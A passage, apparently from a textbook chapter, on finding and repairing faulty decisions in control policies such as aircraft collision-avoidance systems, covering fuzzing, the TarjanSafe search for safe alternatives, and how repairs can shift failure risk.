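| 10 | Climb | No | Not a bug |

A tester who examined only the last 12 seconds would wrongly call the collision unavoidable. The truck collisions that Warner and colleagues classed as unavoidable may also have been avoidable at an earlier point. The fault marks only the last chance to avoid the collision, and a designer might reasonably want the advisory several seconds earlier.

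### Finding the faulty decision

Jain and colleagues find faults in three stages. They start with *fuzzing*, which here means running the policy and choosing outcomes that seem to lead toward failure. The program estimates how close each outcome is to failure, using the numerical conditions that define failure. It then picks the outcome with the smallest estimated distance, or draws one at random with closer outcomes more likely. If several outcomes seem equally close, it can look further ahead.

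The program then takes the states along a failing run and searches for a safe alternative policy from each. The main algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries actions one at a time and accepts an action only if every outcome leads to a safe state. It also accepts a loop that the system can follow forever without failing. The tester can limit the alternative to r departures from the original policy on any run. If one departure is enough, the designers could make that state safe by changing a single decision on each run.

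To locate the fault, the program works backward along the failing run and stores each result to avoid repeating work. A run can contain several faults, because after one bad decision the system may return to a safe state by luck and then make another bad decision.

Jain and colleagues tested five versions of the fuzzing program on 13 kinds of problem, including stacking blocks, balancing a pole and driving a truck along a line. They ran the versions 1,000 times on each problem. No version found a failure in the block-stacking problems. Four kinds of problem had no random outcomes, so all five versions behaved identically on those. In the rest, steering by estimated distance found many more failures than choosing outcomes uniformly at random. Looking ahead without a limit gave the clearest advantage but took by far the most time.

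Each search for a safe alternative had a limit of 30 minutes, but almost all states took a fraction of a second. Searches that allowed only one or two departures from the policy found far fewer bugs and saved no time overall, because the safe alternatives often relied on loops that depart from the policy each time round. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failing runs, and almost always found exactly one. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain a fault, so the remaining 14 per cent must either have started in a state with no guaranteed escape or have been too hard to resolve within the limits.

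These figures don't show how often trained policies are unsafe. When Jain and colleagues trained new policies for a problem, they chose the best-performing one that could still fail.

### What counts as an escape?

A safe alternative in this sense may be useless, because it doesn't have to reach the goal. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space counts as safe. A designer should check what the alternative does before calling the original decision a mistake.

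The definition can also be too forgiving. If every action could cause a crash, no state counts as safe and the policy has no bugs, even if it picks an action with a 1 per cent chance of a crash over one with a one-in-a-billion chance. When the tester has probabilities, it seems better to compare the policy's failure probability with the lowest that any policy could achieve. If the policy fails from some state 10 per cent of the time and the best alternative fails 2 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points of the risk are avoidable.

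Judging the policy with hindsight is a different error. Suppose the policy commits to a climb, an intruder then immediately climbs or descends at random, and the two aircraft collide because both climbed. Descending would have avoided this collision, but it was just as dangerous when the policy had to choose. The alternative used for comparison should also have no better information than the policy had. Jain and colleagues assume that policies see the true state, so applying their method unchanged to a policy with noisy sensors could count failures against it that were avoidable only with information it lacked.

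The method needs a model that lists every action's outcomes, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. Differential stress testing can partly make up for this, because if a baseline survives the same disturbances, the policy could have avoided the failure. If the baseline fails too, the failure may still have been avoidable.

### Five responses

For a failure that merits concern, Kochenderfer and his co-authors list five options in *Policy Validation*:

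- *Change the actions*, for example by adding more extreme manoeuvres.
- *Change the reward*, for example by lowering the penalty for changing advisories.
- *Change the transition model*, for example by raising the acceleration limit so that the aircraft reaches its ordered vertical rate sooner.
- *Improve the solver*, with a finer grid of states or a different approximation.
- *Do not deploy the system.*

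Knowing whether the failure was avoidable narrows the choice of repair. If no policy using the present actions could have avoided it from any state on the run, a new reward or a better solver won't help with that run. The designers need stronger manoeuvres or a more capable aircraft. Raising the acceleration limit in the simulation fixes the problem only if the aircraft can accelerate that fast. Otherwise the simulation will no longer show a failure that can still happen in flight.

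If the failure was avoidable, the designers can look for a policy with a higher expected return under their own reward. If one exists, the solver missed it; otherwise, the risky behaviour is optimal under that reward. With the textbook's penalties, an optimal policy will avoid one change of advisory even if doing so adds up to 1 percentage point to the chance of collision. Raising the relative penalty for collisions makes the policy safer but gives pilots more changes of advisory.

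An unavoidable failure still matters for the decision to deploy. It belongs in the failure probability because people would be hurt even though the policy isn't at fault. The operator may be able to reduce that risk in other ways, such as keeping aircraft further apart.

### After a repair

A repaired policy is a new policy, so the old results no longer apply to it. Replaying the saved disturbances shows only whether the repair handles that sequence. Once the policy acts differently, the same disturbances lead to other states, and an adversary might choose different disturbances.

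Here are two attempted repairs to the system with three safety margins:

| Policy | From margin 2: stay, slip, crash | From margin 1: recover, stay, crash | Likeliest crash | Crash within 3 steps | Crash within 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 54% |
| Repair A | 0.70, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 68% |
| Repair B | 0.901, 0.09, 0.009 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 65% |

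Repair A makes the original failure, an immediate crash from margin 2, ten times less likely, but the system now slips to margin 1 much more often. A new search would find that slipping and then crashing has a probability of 3 per cent. A tester who checked only the original failure would miss this and approve the repair.

Over 40 steps, Repair B crashes in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 54 per cent for the original, because it recovers slowly from margin 1 and so gives the system many more chances to crash there. A new search wouldn't expose this problem. Repair B's most likely crash is slightly less probable than the original's, so it ranks best of the three by that measure.

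The comparison also depends on the length of the test. Over three steps, the total failure probabilities of Repair B and the original differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, because the system can spend little time at margin 1. To compare the policies fairly, the tester has to estimate these probabilities over runs as long as those in actual use.
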